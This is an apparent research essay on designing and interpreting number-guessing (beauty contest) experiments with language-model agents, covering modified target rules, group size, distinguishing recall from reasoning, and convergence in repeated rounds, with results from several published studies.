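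People seem to play in much the same way whether they are paid by distance or compete for a prize. Hanaki and colleagues cite two earlier studies that used payment by distance, one of them by Güth and colleagues, and neither found a difference in behaviour. Language models may be more sensitive to the difference because the reward is only a sentence in their prompt. "Closest to 2/3 of the average wins" is close to how textbooks describe the classic game, and payment by distance would make the prompt look less familiar. Keeping the prize makes the results easier to compare with those of Pan and colleagues.

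### A player's own number and the size of the group

When the average includes a player's own number, as in Pan and colleagues' game, the correction for it matters most in small groups. Suppose three agents play under the rule 5 + 1/2 × average, and one of them expects the other two to average 50. If it reports 30, as it would in a large group, the average is 43.3 and the target is 26.7, so it misses. To hit the target, its number x has to satisfy

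x = 5 + 1/2 × (100 + x)/3

which gives x = 26. A researcher who marks 26 as an arithmetic error in a group of three would be penalising the more careful agent.

In general, a player's best number responds to the others' average with a slope of p(n − 1)/(n − p), where n is the number of players. For three players and p = 1/2, this is 0.4 instead of 0.5. The correction also differs between positive and negative slopes, so with three players 2/3 becomes 0.57 but −2/3 becomes −0.36. Hanaki and colleagues wanted the two rules to be equally steep, so they left each player's own number out of the average. Every player then has a slightly different target, which makes the instructions longer.

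In a small group, an agent can also win without guessing close to the target. If two of three agents report 50 and the third reports 0, the average is 33.3 and the target is 21.7. The agent that reported 0 wins because it is 21.7 away from the target, while the others are 28.3 away. An agent that recited the answer to the classic game would therefore beat two agents that had not reasoned at all, even though the rule was designed to detect recitation. If all the other agents report 50, an agent that reports 0 would also win with four players, but it would tie with five and lose with six or more.

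Leaving the player's own number out of the average does not remove the difference between small and large groups. Hanaki and colleagues simulated a player whose opponents choose at random, under the rule 20 + 2/3 × average. The expected target is 53.3 for any group size, but in a group of three the number most likely to win was 46.7, because a winner only has to be closer to the target than each of the other two players. With six or more players, the number most likely to win was about 53.3.

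Groups of two are the least suitable because one number never loses, whatever the opponent does. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) notes that larger groups have no such number. According to Hahn and colleagues, one player's influence becomes negligible in groups of more than several dozen. With 50 players and the rule 5 + 1/2 × average, the exact best response when the others average 50 is 29.8. Ignoring the player's own effect on the average gives 30, so the difference should rarely matter.

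The prompt should also state the number of players, which Pan and colleagues left out. Otherwise an agent could reasonably assume it has three opponents or three thousand. For repeated rounds, 20 separate groups of 50 agents are better than one group of 1,000. Agents in the same group all react to the same winning numbers, so a single group produces only one sequence of results, and an unusual first round could affect all later rounds.

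### Candidate rules

Researchers can also run most of these rules with people for comparison. Veconlab, a program for playing the guessing game in class, lets the organiser add a constant to the target. The table is for games with real-number guesses, a prize for the closest player and groups of several dozen.

| Rule | Equilibrium | First three steps from 50 | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
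| 2/3 × average | 0 | 33.3, 22.2, 14.8 | How agents play the classic game, but a report of 0 may be recall |
| 5 + 1/2 × average | 10 | 30, 20, 15 | Recall of 0, but doubling the 5 or stopping at a round number also gives 10 |
| 6.3 + 0.55 × average | 14 | 33.8, 24.9, 20.0 | Whether agents can find the equilibrium without those shortcuts, provided they can handle decimals |
| 35.1 + 0.55 × average | 78 | 62.6, 69.5, 73.3 | Whether agents have only learned to choose low numbers |
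| 1.4 + 0.9 × average | 14 | 46.4, 43.2, 40.2 | Whether agents solve the equation in a single round; too slow for repeated rounds |
| 20 + 2/3 × average | 60 | 53.3, 55.6, 57.0 | How agents compare with the students, though 50 is already close to the equilibrium |
| 100 − 2/3 × average | 60 | 66.7, 55.6, 63.0 | Whether agents notice the minus sign; closeness to 60 is weak evidence of deep reasoning |
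| 150 − 3/2 × average | 60 | 75, 37.5, 93.75 | Whether agents do anything other than take one step per round |

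## Judging first-round answers

In the first round, no winning number exists yet, so an agent cannot get close to 10 by copying one. First-round answers are also independent of each other, unlike later answers from the same group.

This evidence is reliable only if the prompt contains no numbers that the agent might copy. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, added worked examples to their instructions because these helped the models answer questions about the best response to given numbers. But an example in which somebody wins with 14 also gives the agent a number to copy and a hint that low numbers win. An experimenter who needs examples can include one in which a high number wins and one in which a low number wins.

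A one-shot game, which ends after a single round, provides the same kind of evidence as the first round of a repeated game. Kader and Lee ran the classic game in one-shot and ten-round versions, and the models' first answers in the ten-round version roughly matched their one-shot answers.

### Sorting answers under 5 + 1/2 × average

In a large group, an agent that expects the average to be A should report 5 + A/2. A report of r is therefore right for an agent that expects an average of 2 × (r − 5). The last column of the table gives this average.

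| Reported number | How an agent may have reached it | Average that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Picking the middle of the range | 90 |
| 30 | One step from 50 | 50 |
| 20 | Two steps | 30 |
| 15 | Three steps | 20 |
| 10 | Solving x = 5 + x/2, or taking many steps and rounding | 10 |
| 0 | Reciting the answer to the classic game | −10, which is impossible |

An agent that reports 50 probably hasn't thought about the target, since it would have little reason to expect an average of 90. Reports of 30, 20 and 15 show that the agent has read the rule, including the constant, and applied it at least once. They don't show that the agent would fail to find the equilibrium. A report of 10 is the best single sign of understanding, although an agent could also get 10 by doubling the constant, 5.

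A report of 0 is the clearest sign of recall, because no expectation about the others makes 0 a better choice than 5. But it is not proof, because some of the agents in the AgentScope experiment reasoned correctly for several steps before they reported 0. A researcher should therefore read the full written answer of any agent that reports 0.

Several other answers suggest particular mistakes. An agent that reports 25 has probably halved 50 and forgotten to add 5, and one that reports 33 has probably used the two-thirds of the classic game. An agent that starts from 100, the top of the range, instead of from 50 gets 55 after one step and 32.5 after two. An answer of 12.5 is ambiguous, because an agent can reach it by taking four correct steps or by taking two steps without adding 5.

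Some of these numbers are close together, so the experimenter should define narrow categories before looking at the data. Counting only answers within 0.5 of a listed number keeps 30 separate from 32.5. The remaining answers can go into their own category.

The average of the first answers is a poor substitute for this count. If half the agents report 0 and half report 20, the average is 10, although no agent reported 10. Published averages can come from such mixtures. In one game in *Strategizing with AI*, Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 2.74 with a standard deviation of 11.22. Since no answer can be negative, most of its answers must have been at or near 0 and a few much higher.

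A hundred answers are enough to estimate roughly how often agents answer 0. If none of the hundred is 0, the true share is probably below about 3%. If ten are, it is probably between 6% and 17%.

### How models answer one-shot games

Most published results concern the classic game, where the equilibrium is 0. Early chat models often chose numbers near the middle of the range. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* reports that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Claude 2 both answered 50 when given a three-player version in February 2024. In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) had ten GPT-3.5 agents play 20 rounds as part of the GAMA-Bench set of games. The agents chose 50 or a number close to it in the first round.

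Later models chose lower numbers. *Strategizing with AI* reports results for five models available in 2024, each of which gave 50 separate answers in each of 16 versions of the game. In the version based on Nagel's experiment, with 18 players and a target of two-thirds of the average, Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 9.82, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 17.76, GPT-4o mini 17.98 and GPT-4o 21.16. Only Llama 3.1-8B, the smallest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, averaged 35.68, close to the students' average of 36.73.

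Kader and Lee compared three standard models with three reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. Each model gave 100 independent answers to each version of the game. Most versions had 11 players, and the prompt asked the model to act as a human decision maker playing against humans.

They summarised the answers with the cognitive hierarchy model, which is related to level-k reasoning but assumes that a player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels, not only the level just below. If players take 1.5 steps on average, a player who takes two steps expects 40% of the others to choose without strategy and 60% to take one step. In the classic game, they would average 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so the player reports 26.7. Under the rule 5 + 1/2 × average, a player who expects the same mixture reports 24. A number between two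 level-k steps can therefore come from careful reasoning.

The table gives the estimated average number of steps. The estimates for people come from earlier experiments.

| Player | 2/3 × average | 1/2 × average | 4/3 × average | 2/3 × average, two players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
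| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.42 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 7.09 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (reasoning) | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.00 | 2.33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2.46 | 2.12 | 0.00 | 1.86 |
| People | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

All six models took fewer steps when the multiplier was 1/2 instead of 2/3, even though halving a number is easier. With a multiplier of 4/3, the equilibrium is 100 and each step leads to a higher number. Only o1-preview did noticeably better than chance in that game. Kader and Lee suggest that the models' training data mostly described games in which the numbers fall.

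These estimates are rough. The estimate for people in the classic game is zero steps, but it comes from Nagel's students, whose answers clustered near 33 and 22. For Claude 4 Sonnet in the same game, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 4.23. Counts of the reported numbers would be easier to interpret.

Kader and Lee also tested whether the models could find the best number when they knew everyone else's choices. One question listed ten opponents' numbers: 0, 80, 43, 70, 21, 33, 37, 18, 50 and 50. Any whole number from 22 to 31 wins in the classic game. The models answered such questions correctly, so most of their low estimates must come from how they predicted the other players. The same list can be used to test the rule 5 + 1/2 × average, where any whole number from 22 to 28 wins.

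Their test most similar to a game with an equilibrium of 10 was a series of 16 two-player games from an experiment by Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006). The players have different ranges and multipliers, and each earns more the closer their number is to their own target. In the first game, one player chooses from 300 to 900 and aims for 1.3 times the other's number. The other chooses from 300 to 500 and aims for 1.5 times the first player's number. In equilibrium, the second player chooses the maximum of 500 and the first chooses 1.3 × 500 = 650. An agent that has memorised only the answer to the classic game cannot find this equilibrium.

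GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash got almost all the questions about best responses in these games wrong, so Kader and Lee did not have them play. Of the other four models, only the reasoning models chose the equilibrium in a substantial share of their answers. o1-preview chose it more often than people did in 12 of the 16 games, Claude 4 Sonnet in 10, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 3. These results are good evidence that some models could work out an unfamiliar equilibrium from the numbers in a prompt. The games were published in 2006, but few people write about them, so recall is a less likely explanation than in the classic game.

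Teo's experiment with Qwen 2.5 models, published in June 2026, shows why a number near the equilibrium can mean very little. Teo collected 30 answers to the classic game for each combination of model size and settings. With some exceptions, larger models reported lower numbers, as one would expect if they reasoned further. But the largest, with 32 billion parameters, reported 44.44 almost every time, even when a high temperature made its wording more random. That number is 100 × 2/3 × 2/3, so the model may have started from the top of the range and stopped after two steps.

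When Teo ran the 3-billion-parameter model heavily compressed, to four bits per parameter, it averaged about 0.91, very close to the equilibrium. It averaged 44.51 with eight bits and 39.16 with sixteen. Teo treats the low number as a side effect of the compression. A researcher who scored answers only by their closeness to 0 would have concluded that compression made the model a much better reasoner.

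All of these models are from 2025 or earlier. Models from late 2026 can easily solve x = 5 + x/2, so a good test has to check whether the agent sets up this equation when asked only for a number, and whether it uses the solution when it chooses.

### Knowing the equilibrium but expecting others to miss it

The main objection to judging agents by their first answers is that an agent may have identified 10 as the equilibrium and still report 20. In *Strategizing with AI*, GPT-4o identified 0 as the equilibrium of the classic game in one answer but chose 22, on the grounds that its opponent was a first-year student who would probably choose a number between 20 and 30.

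Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, draws a similar distinction for research that uses models in place of people. A model may fail to work out the theoretical prediction, which a better model or prompt can fix, or it may work out the prediction correctly in a game where people don't follow it, which better reasoning won't fix. Teo also argues that models retrieve the solutions of well-known games and should therefore play close to the theoretical prediction. Averages of around 20 don't fit this argument well if the prediction for the classic game is 0. They fit better if the prediction is a level-k report, which Teo's framework also allows.

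The effect of such expectations is easy to calculate. Suppose a share q of a large group reports 0 because these agents recite the classic answer. The other agents know this, and all of them report the best response x. The average is then (1 − q)·x, and x has to equal the target:

x = 5 + (1 − q)·x/2
x·(1 + q)/2 = 5
x = 10/(1 + q)

If q is 0.2, the right answer is 10/1.2 = 8.33. An agent that reports 8.33 in such a group has understood more than one that reports 10, but it would score worse on closeness to the equilibrium.

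If the share q reports some other number z, the same calculation gives x = (10 + q·z)/(1 + q). The table compares a group in which some agents report 0 with one in which some report 50.

| Share of agents that don't reason | Best response if they report 0 | Best response if they report 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 9.09 | 13.64 |
| 20% | 8.33 | 16.67 |
| 50% | 6.67 | 23.33 |
| Everybody else | 5 | 30 |

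If all the other agents recite 0, the best response is only 5 below the equilibrium of 10, but if they all report 50, it is 20 above. An agent with realistic doubts about its opponents will therefore usually report more than 10. Its expectations could plausibly explain a report of 20, but not a report of 0, because the best response is never below 5.

Common scoring methods don't account for this problem. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures rationality in the guessing game by how close agents' choices are to the equilibrium. Huang and colleagues likewise score the classic game by distance from 0. An agent that correctly predicts an average of 30 and wins with 20 would lose points under either method.

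Descriptions of the opponents change models' guesses. In the 18-player games in *Strategizing with AI*, GPT-4o averaged 23.70 against first-year economics students and 5.90 against the audience of game theory conferences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average fell from 22.78 to 7.40, while Llama's fell only from 41.82 to 37.76. People who attended such conferences averaged 18.98, so the first two models overestimated how close to 0 these opponents would guess.

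These differences reflect more than expectations about opponents, because the prompt also told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as the other players. Claude averaged 6.74 in a group with high scores on a test of careful thinking and 41.94 in a group with low scores. In one answer, it explained that as someone with a low score it tended to go with its first instinct. It was acting as the person described as well as predicting the other players. An experimenter interested in expectations should describe only the opponents, not the agent.

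### Asking for three numbers

The most direct remedy is to ask the agent separately for the equilibrium, the average it expects from the other players, and its own choice. The experimenter can then compare the choice with 5 plus half the expected average.

| Equilibrium | Expected average | Choice | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | The agent has solved the game and expects the others to do the same |
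| 10 | 30 | 20 | It has solved the game, expects the others to take one step, and responds correctly |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | It has solved the game but ignores its own forecast |
| 0 | 30 | 20 | It responds correctly but recites the classic equilibrium |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | It recites the classic answer throughout, since its own forecast calls for 5 |

A first answer of 20 alone could not distinguish the second row from the fourth.

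*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* describes a similar test with 72 students. They played the classic game, distributed 17 tokens over 20 ranges of numbers to forecast the choices of the other people in the room, and later chose a number in a nine-player game after seeing all the opponents' choices. In this last task, 82% chose a winning number, but only 24% had made a choice in a two-player game that was a correct response to their own forecast.

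The question about the equilibrium should come after the agent chooses a number, because it reveals that there is an equilibrium to find. If the forecast also comes after the choice, the agent can make up a forecast that fits the number it has already reported. One solution is to ask half of the agents for a forecast before they choose and the other half afterwards. A third group that reports only a number would show whether the extra questions change the choices.

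### Telling agents what to expect

An experimenter can also remove the uncertainty by telling agents how their opponents will play. Huang and colleagues tried three such descriptions on GPT-4o in the classic game:

- When the prompt described the others as smart and certain to choose 0, GPT-4o chose 0 in the first round and in every later one.
- When the prompt described them only as smart, GPT-4o did not start at 0 but reached it within a few rounds.
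- When the prompt described them as stupid and choosing at random, GPT-4o's own choices looked random, although the best answer was about 33.

The last result is the most informative. Random choices average about 50, so GPT-4o could infer the average from the description, and doubts about its opponents' reasoning cannot excuse its answers. Huang and colleagues do not report the numbers it chose, so it is unclear how far they were from 33. The first result shows very little because the prompt contained the number to report.

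Under the rule 5 + 1/2 × average, an agent in a large group should report about 30 if the others choose at random and about 5 if they all report 0. A better test is to fix everybody else's report at an unusual number, such as 64. The right answer is then about 37, which is not one of the usual steps and is unrelated to the equilibrium of 10. An agent that still reports 10 may have found the equilibrium, but it does not understand when to play it.

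These prompts test whether an agent can respond to a known average, which it can do without finding the equilibrium. To test both skills, a prompt can explain, without giving the number, that all the other players have worked out the equilibrium and will report it. The agent then has to find 10 itself, and any other answer is a mistake. But the word "equilibrium" reveals what kind of solution to look for, so this version cannot show whether the agent would have looked for one unprompted.

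### Playing against one opponent

With two players, there is one number a player can choose and never lose, whatever the opponent does. Groups of two are therefore a good test of whether agents can solve the game.

Suppose the players report a and b, with a lower than b, and let m be the mean of the two numbers. The distance from the mean to the target is

target − m = 5 + m/2 − m = (10 − m)/2

The mean m is halfway between a and b, so the number on the target's side of the mean wins. If the mean is above 10, the target is below it and the lower number wins. If the mean is below 10, the target is above it and the higher number wins. If the mean is exactly 10, the players tie. The same holds for any rule with a slope p below 1, with x* in place of 10, because target − m = (1 − p)·(x* − m).

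Suppose one player reports 10. If the opponent reports more than 10, the mean is above 10 and the lower number, 10, wins. If the opponent reports less than 10, the mean is below 10 and the higher number, again 10, wins. Reporting 10 therefore beats every other number and ties with itself. This makes 10 weakly dominant, so an agent that wants to win has no reason to report anything else, whatever it expects from its opponent.

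For example, if the reports are 10 and 50, the mean is 30 and the target is 20, so 10 wins. If they are 10 and 0, the mean is 5 and the target is 7.5, so 10 wins again. In general, whoever is closer to 10 wins.

In the classic two-player game, 0 is the dominant choice, so GPT-4o's answer of 22 against a first-year student was a mistake, although the same reasoning could have been sensible in a large group. Most people also miss the dominant choice. Only about 10% of students and just over a third of researchers at economics and psychology conferences chose 0.

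The other models in *Strategizing with AI* made similar mistakes. The table gives their average answers in the two-player game.

| Player | Against a first-year economics student | Against a member of a conference audience |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25.52 | 10.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.48 | 14.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.34 | 10.30 |
| GPT-4o | 24.14 | 15.40 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.70 | 45.52 |
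| People | 35.57 | 21.73 |

If the models had noticed that 0 never loses, the description of the opponent would have made no difference. Four of the five reported much lower numbers against the conference audience, so they were still trying to predict their opponent. (The figures for people compare members of each group playing among themselves.)

*Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* reports similar results for agents that had to predict the opponent's number before choosing their own. Over 25 games per model, the averages ranged from 11.2 for GPT-4o to 29.7 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and no agent chose 0. The instruction to predict the opponent's number may have contributed to this, because it suggests that the prediction matters. Also, in the paper's formal definition of the game, a player's payoff depends on their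 distance from the target, so 0 is not dominant and the best response to 30 is 15. How serious the agents' mistake was depends on whether their prompt described this payoff rule.

The only clear success Kader and Lee found was o1-preview in the two-player game, where it answered almost like a fully rational player. None of the other five models averaged more than 2.33 steps. Yet all six had correctly answered a question about an opponent who chooses 20, against whom any lower number wins. The weaker models got this case right but didn't conclude that 0 is safe against every number.

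Since 0 is also the well-known answer to the classic game, o1-preview may have succeeded by recalling it. A two-player game with the rule 5 + 1/2 × average rules this out, because reciting 0 and always going lower than the opponent both lead away from the equilibrium of 10. The prompt has to state that there are exactly two players and that the closer one wins. If payoffs depend on distance from the target instead, the best response to 50 is 23.3, and an agent's best answer again depends on what it expects its opponent to report. The researcher should also score the reported numbers rather than the wins, since an agent that recites 0 still beats any opponent who reports more than 20.

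## Judging convergence over repeated rounds

Agents that merely copy the last winning number end up at 10 without knowing that it is the equilibrium. Pan and colleagues, however, took their agents' gradual approach to 10 as a sign that the agents understood the game.

### Copying the last winning number

Under the copying rule, each agent reports the last winning number. If every agent does this and the last winning number was w, the average is also w and the next winning number is 5 + w/2. The gap to 10 therefore halves each round, as it does with each level-k step. Agents that average 50 in the first round and then copy produce winning numbers of 30, 20, 15 and 12.5, the same sequence as level-k reasoning. They do this without calculating anything, because the experimenter's program works out each winning number from the average and the agents repeat it in the next round.

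Copying can also hide a failed first round. If all the agents recite the classic answer of 0, the first winning number is 5. If they then copy the previous winning number each round, they report 5, 7.5 and 8.75, and are soon close to 10. A researcher who looked only at the later rounds would not notice that every agent got the first answer wrong.

People imitate winners too. Mohlin, Ostling and Wang classify the beauty contest as a winner-takes-all game, and argue that players in such games learn faster by imitating winners than by repeating what has worked for them.

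An agent may also arrive at the last winning number by calculation. Pan and colleagues print an answer from a classic game in which the last winning number was 15.90. The agent worked out that the average had been 23.85, assumed that the others would report roughly the same numbers again, and took two-thirds of 23.85, which is 15.90. It then reported 15.89 because it wrongly believed that the rules forbade repeating the winning number. This one step of reasoning from the last average always gives the same number as copying, so one cannot tell from the reported number whether an agent took the step or copied.

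### Where other simple rules settle

Agents can react to the winning number in other ways. Suppose they all report a + b·w, where a and b are fixed numbers. The group comes to rest when the winning number no longer changes:

w = 5 + (a + b·w)/2
w = (10 + a)/(2 − b)

If agents copy the last winning number, a = 0 and b = 1, and the winning number settles at 10. If they report one less than the last winning number, a = −1 and b = 1, and the winning number settles at 9 while they report 8. If they report two-thirds of the last winning number, it settles at 7.5 while they report 5. The table shows the results of several rules, starting from a first winning number of 30.

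| Rule for the next report | Winning numbers in rounds 2 to 6 | Final winning number | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the last winning number | 20, 15, 12.5, 11.25, 10.63 | 10 | 10 |
| Report one less | 19.5, 14.25, 11.63, 10.31, 9.66 | 9 | 8 |
| Report two-thirds of it | 15, 10, 8.33, 7.78, 7.59 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Halve it and forget to add 5 | 12.5, 8.13, 7.03, 6.76, 6.69 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Halve it and add 5 | 15, 11.25, 10.31, 10.08, 10.02 | 10 | 10 |
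| Report 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 |

The exact resting point is therefore evidence about how the agents play. A group that settles on reports of 8 sees a winning number of 9 every round, and any agent that switched to 9 would win alone. If nobody switches, the agents have not understood the rule well enough to use what they see. The resting point in the classic game does not provide this evidence, because every rule based on the last winning number, except the one that adds 5, leads to 0. The equilibrium there is at the edge of the range, so undercutting cannot push a group past it.

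The answers Pan and colleagues print suggest that these rules are realistic. After a winning number of 12.77 in the classic game, one agent reported 12.7 and another reported 8.51, two-thirds of 12.77. In their game with three different models, most agents reported numbers close to the last winning number, and about 59.7% of the reports were below it.

An agent that reports slightly less than the last winning number is hard to detect. If every agent reported 0.07 less, as the agent with 12.7 did, the winning number would settle at 9.93. If agents follow different rules, the winning number can settle anywhere between the values those rules lead to separately. With half the agents copying and half reporting two-thirds, it settles at 8.57, although no single rule in the table leads there. A researcher should therefore sort the individual reports by whether they are above, equal to or below the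 last winning number, and by how much.

The numbers also take time to reach their resting point. Under the two-thirds rule, the winning number in round 3 is exactly 10. In round 5, the group that always reports one less is closer to 10 than the group that copies, even though it is heading for 9. Stopping the experiment at either round would favor the wrong agents. Ten rounds are enough to separate all the resting points in the table. Pan and colleagues report that the numbers gradually approached 10, but this would also be true of the early rounds of a group heading for 9.

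### How fast the gap closes

Copying and halving-then-adding-5 both lead to 10, so the resting point cannot tell them apart, but their speed can. A simple measure of speed is the ratio of successive gaps to the equilibrium:

ratio = |average in this round − x*| / |average in the previous round − x*|

A ratio of 1 means that the group is not moving closer to the equilibrium, and a ratio of 0 means that the group has reached it. Under the rule 5 + 1/2 × average, agents that copy the last winning number produce a ratio of 0.5. Agents that go one step further and apply the rule once to that number produce a ratio of 0.25. If each agent moves only halfway from its own last report to the last winning number, the ratio is 0.75.

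In the classic game, the equilibrium is 0, so the ratio is each round's average guess divided by the previous round's. If every agent copies the last winning number, the ratio is 2/3, or 0.67. If every agent guesses two-thirds of that number, the ratio is 4/9, or 0.44. Multiplying the guess by two-thirds once more gives 8/27, or 0.30.

Pan and colleagues give the average reports of their Qwen2-72B agents in rounds 3 and 5 of the classic game. These averages are two rounds apart, so the ratio per round is the square root of the ratio of the round 5 average to the round 3 average.

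| Prompt | Average in round 3 | Average in round 5 | Ratio per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 35.30 | 25.16 | 0.84 |
| Step-by-step | 6.11 | 2.02 | 0.57 |
| Rational players | 1.55 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Rational players who adapt | 1.69 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

With the direct prompt, the agents' guesses fell from 35.30 to 25.16, more slowly than if every agent had just copied the winning number. A group would move at this speed if about half the agents repeated their own last number and the other half copied the winning number. The guesses converged somewhat, but this gives no reason to think that the agents reasoned about the game.

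With the step-by-step prompt, the agents converged faster than copiers would, so at least some of them were not just copying. Their speed was within the human range, since the medians in two of Nagel's groups fell at ratios of about 0.67 and 0.44. Agents told that all players were rational converged faster still, as if they reported a number three steps below the last average.

But a low ratio in the classic game does not prove that agents are reasoning, because recalling the known answer also lowers it. Suppose that in every round 14% of the agents recite 0 and the rest copy. The average then falls to 0.86 × 0.67 = 0.57 of its previous value, which matches the ratio for the step-by-step prompt. If 55% recite 0, the ratio is 0.30. Such shares are plausible, since more than 30% of the MistralAI-8×22B agents reported about 0 in their first answer. The ratios also become unreliable near the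 equilibrium. In a group of 1,000, one agent reporting 50 adds 0.05 to the average, which is more than a third of 0.14.

Under the rule 5 + 1/2 × average, agents that keep reciting 0 would be detectable because they would hold the winning number below the equilibrium of 10. If a share q of the group reports 0 in every round and the rest copy the previous winning number, the winning number settles at 10/(1 + q), which is 8.77 when 14% recite 0 and 6.45 when 55% do. The speed of convergence and the final value are therefore much more informative together than either is alone. The averages for the AgentScope run under this rule are unpublished, so nobody can calculate its ratio.

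Some published measures of convergence speed work only when the equilibrium is 0. *Strategic Interactions between Large Language Models-based Agents in Beauty Contests* (Lu, 2024) divides the fall in an agent's number by its previous number. If copiers go from 30 to 20 under the new rule, this measure gives 0.33, and if they go from 12.5 to 11.25, it gives 0.10. The group would seem to be slowing down, even though the gap to the equilibrium of 10 halves both times.

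A sudden jump to 10 would be better evidence than any steady ratio, but the round in which it happens matters. After winning numbers of 30, 20 and 15, an agent can find 10 without having read the rule at all. The differences are 10 and 5, so if they keep halving, the series ends at 10. Tembine and colleagues describe a general version of this shortcut, Aitken's method, which estimates the limit of a series from three successive values:

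30 − (20 − 30)² / (15 − 2 × 20 + 30) = 30 − 100/5 = 10

An agent that jumps to 10 in the fourth round may have done something similar. In the second round, it has seen only 30, which gives it no reason to choose 10 unless it uses the rule.

### What language models have done in repeated games

Lu studied repeated play in more detail than most. In the first experiment, nine agents, each based on a different model from 2023 or earlier, played the classic game for six rounds, and Lu repeated this 30 times. The highest permitted number varied from game to game. Before each round, the agents saw everyone's choices, the average, two-thirds of the average and the winner from up to three past rounds.

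Most of the models moved towards 0, and Claude 1, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were close to it by the sixth round. Lu measured each report against the previous round's average, as Nagel had done, and found that the models' mean depth of reasoning stayed between 0 and 1.4 steps. A model that repeats the last winning number scores one step on this scale, so these models came close to the equilibrium while doing, on average, little more than copying that number.

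Convergence still required some ability, because the agents had to at least read the results and respond to them. ChatGLM3 reasoned less deeply as the rounds went on, Llama 2 seemed to choose at random, and ChatGLM2 could not produce usable answers.

For the second experiment, Lu put ten agents in each group and mixed two models in different proportions. GPT-3.5 had taken about one step of reasoning in one-shot games and PaLM, an early Google model, about none. Over five rounds with a range of 0 to 100, the groups behaved as follows:

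- In a group of ten GPT-3.5 agents, the numbers fell slowly.
- In a group of ten PaLM agents, they stayed around 50.
- In the three mixed groups, both models moved to lower numbers, and mostly faster than in the groups with only one model. A single GPT-3.5 agent among nine PaLM agents was enough.

Lu concludes that mixed groups help all agents learn and compares the result with mixed-ability classes in schools. The published version, Lu (2025), *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, keeps this conclusion.

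Copying is a simpler explanation for the PaLM agents' behavior. When asked for their reasons, some said that they had followed the previous winner. If ten agents all report 50, they tie, and there is no lower number to copy. GPT-3.5 agents tended to move to two-thirds of the last average, and once one of them had won with a lower number, the PaLM agents could follow it without learning anything about the game.

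In a third experiment, some of the ten players were programs that always reported 0. The agents were told in the prompt that some opponents would do this, but not how many. The most revealing case had five GPT-3.5 agents and five programs. The agents started at about 66.67, so the average was 33.3 and the target was 22.2. In the second round they reported 22.2, in some cases to more than ten decimal places. But the programs still reported 0, so the average fell to 11.1 and the target to 7.4, which was closer to 0 than to 22.2. The GPT-3.5 agents never won a round, but their numbers still fell towards 0, as they would have if the agents had understood the game.

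PaLM agents in the same situation either stayed at 50 or jumped straight to 0. Those that jumped explained that 0 had won the last round, so their playing the equilibrium doesn't show that they had found it themselves. Opponents that play the equilibrium are a poor choice for a test because they show the agents the answer.

These models are old, but their results prove that agents can converge without understanding.

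#### The claim that agents keep a fixed level

Teo argues that language models hold the same level of reasoning from round to round. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Pan and colleagues and by Lu, in which the numbers fall steadily, but Teo ran the guessing game for only one round. Teo's evidence about repeated play comes from a game in which four players each received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and could pay them into a shared pot. Every token paid in returned 0.4 tokens to each player, so a player always earned more by keeping it.

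People in an earlier experiment with this game reduced their payments by 0.91 tokens a round. The Qwen 2.5 agents raised theirs by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, depending on the size of the model. In a separate test, Teo told the agents the average payment of the other players and asked for a response. The largest model paid about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token the others paid, much as people do, but this did not lead to a decline in payments over the rounds.

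Agents with a fixed level of reasoning can still converge in the guessing game. An agent that always takes one step from the last average starts from a lower number each round, so its reports fall even though its reasoning never deepens. Nagel's students behaved roughly this way, but with about two steps. Falling numbers therefore neither support nor contradict the claim that agents keep a fixed level. Teo also mentions a benchmark in which larger models stopped cooperating in an announced last round, so the finding may not extend to them.

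#### A proof that reasoning leads to equilibrium

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) proves that if all agents are "reasonably reasoning", their play ends up close to a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. Such an agent uses the rules of probability to update its beliefs about the other players from what they do, and eventually chooses something close to the best response to those beliefs.

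A second result covers agents that look only one round ahead. If they predict the others' next choices and respond to those predictions, they end up close to an equilibrium of the single round. This is the relevant result for a guessing game with a separate prize in each round.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so they do not calculate an exact best response. Kang assumes that an agent picks one hypothesis about its opponents at random, weighted by its beliefs, and plays the best response to it. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the expected loss is no larger than the chance that two independent draws would give different hypotheses. If an agent thinks it 75% likely that the others copy and 25% likely that they report 10, that chance is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375. Once the results have raised its confidence in copying to 99%, the chance falls to about 0.02.

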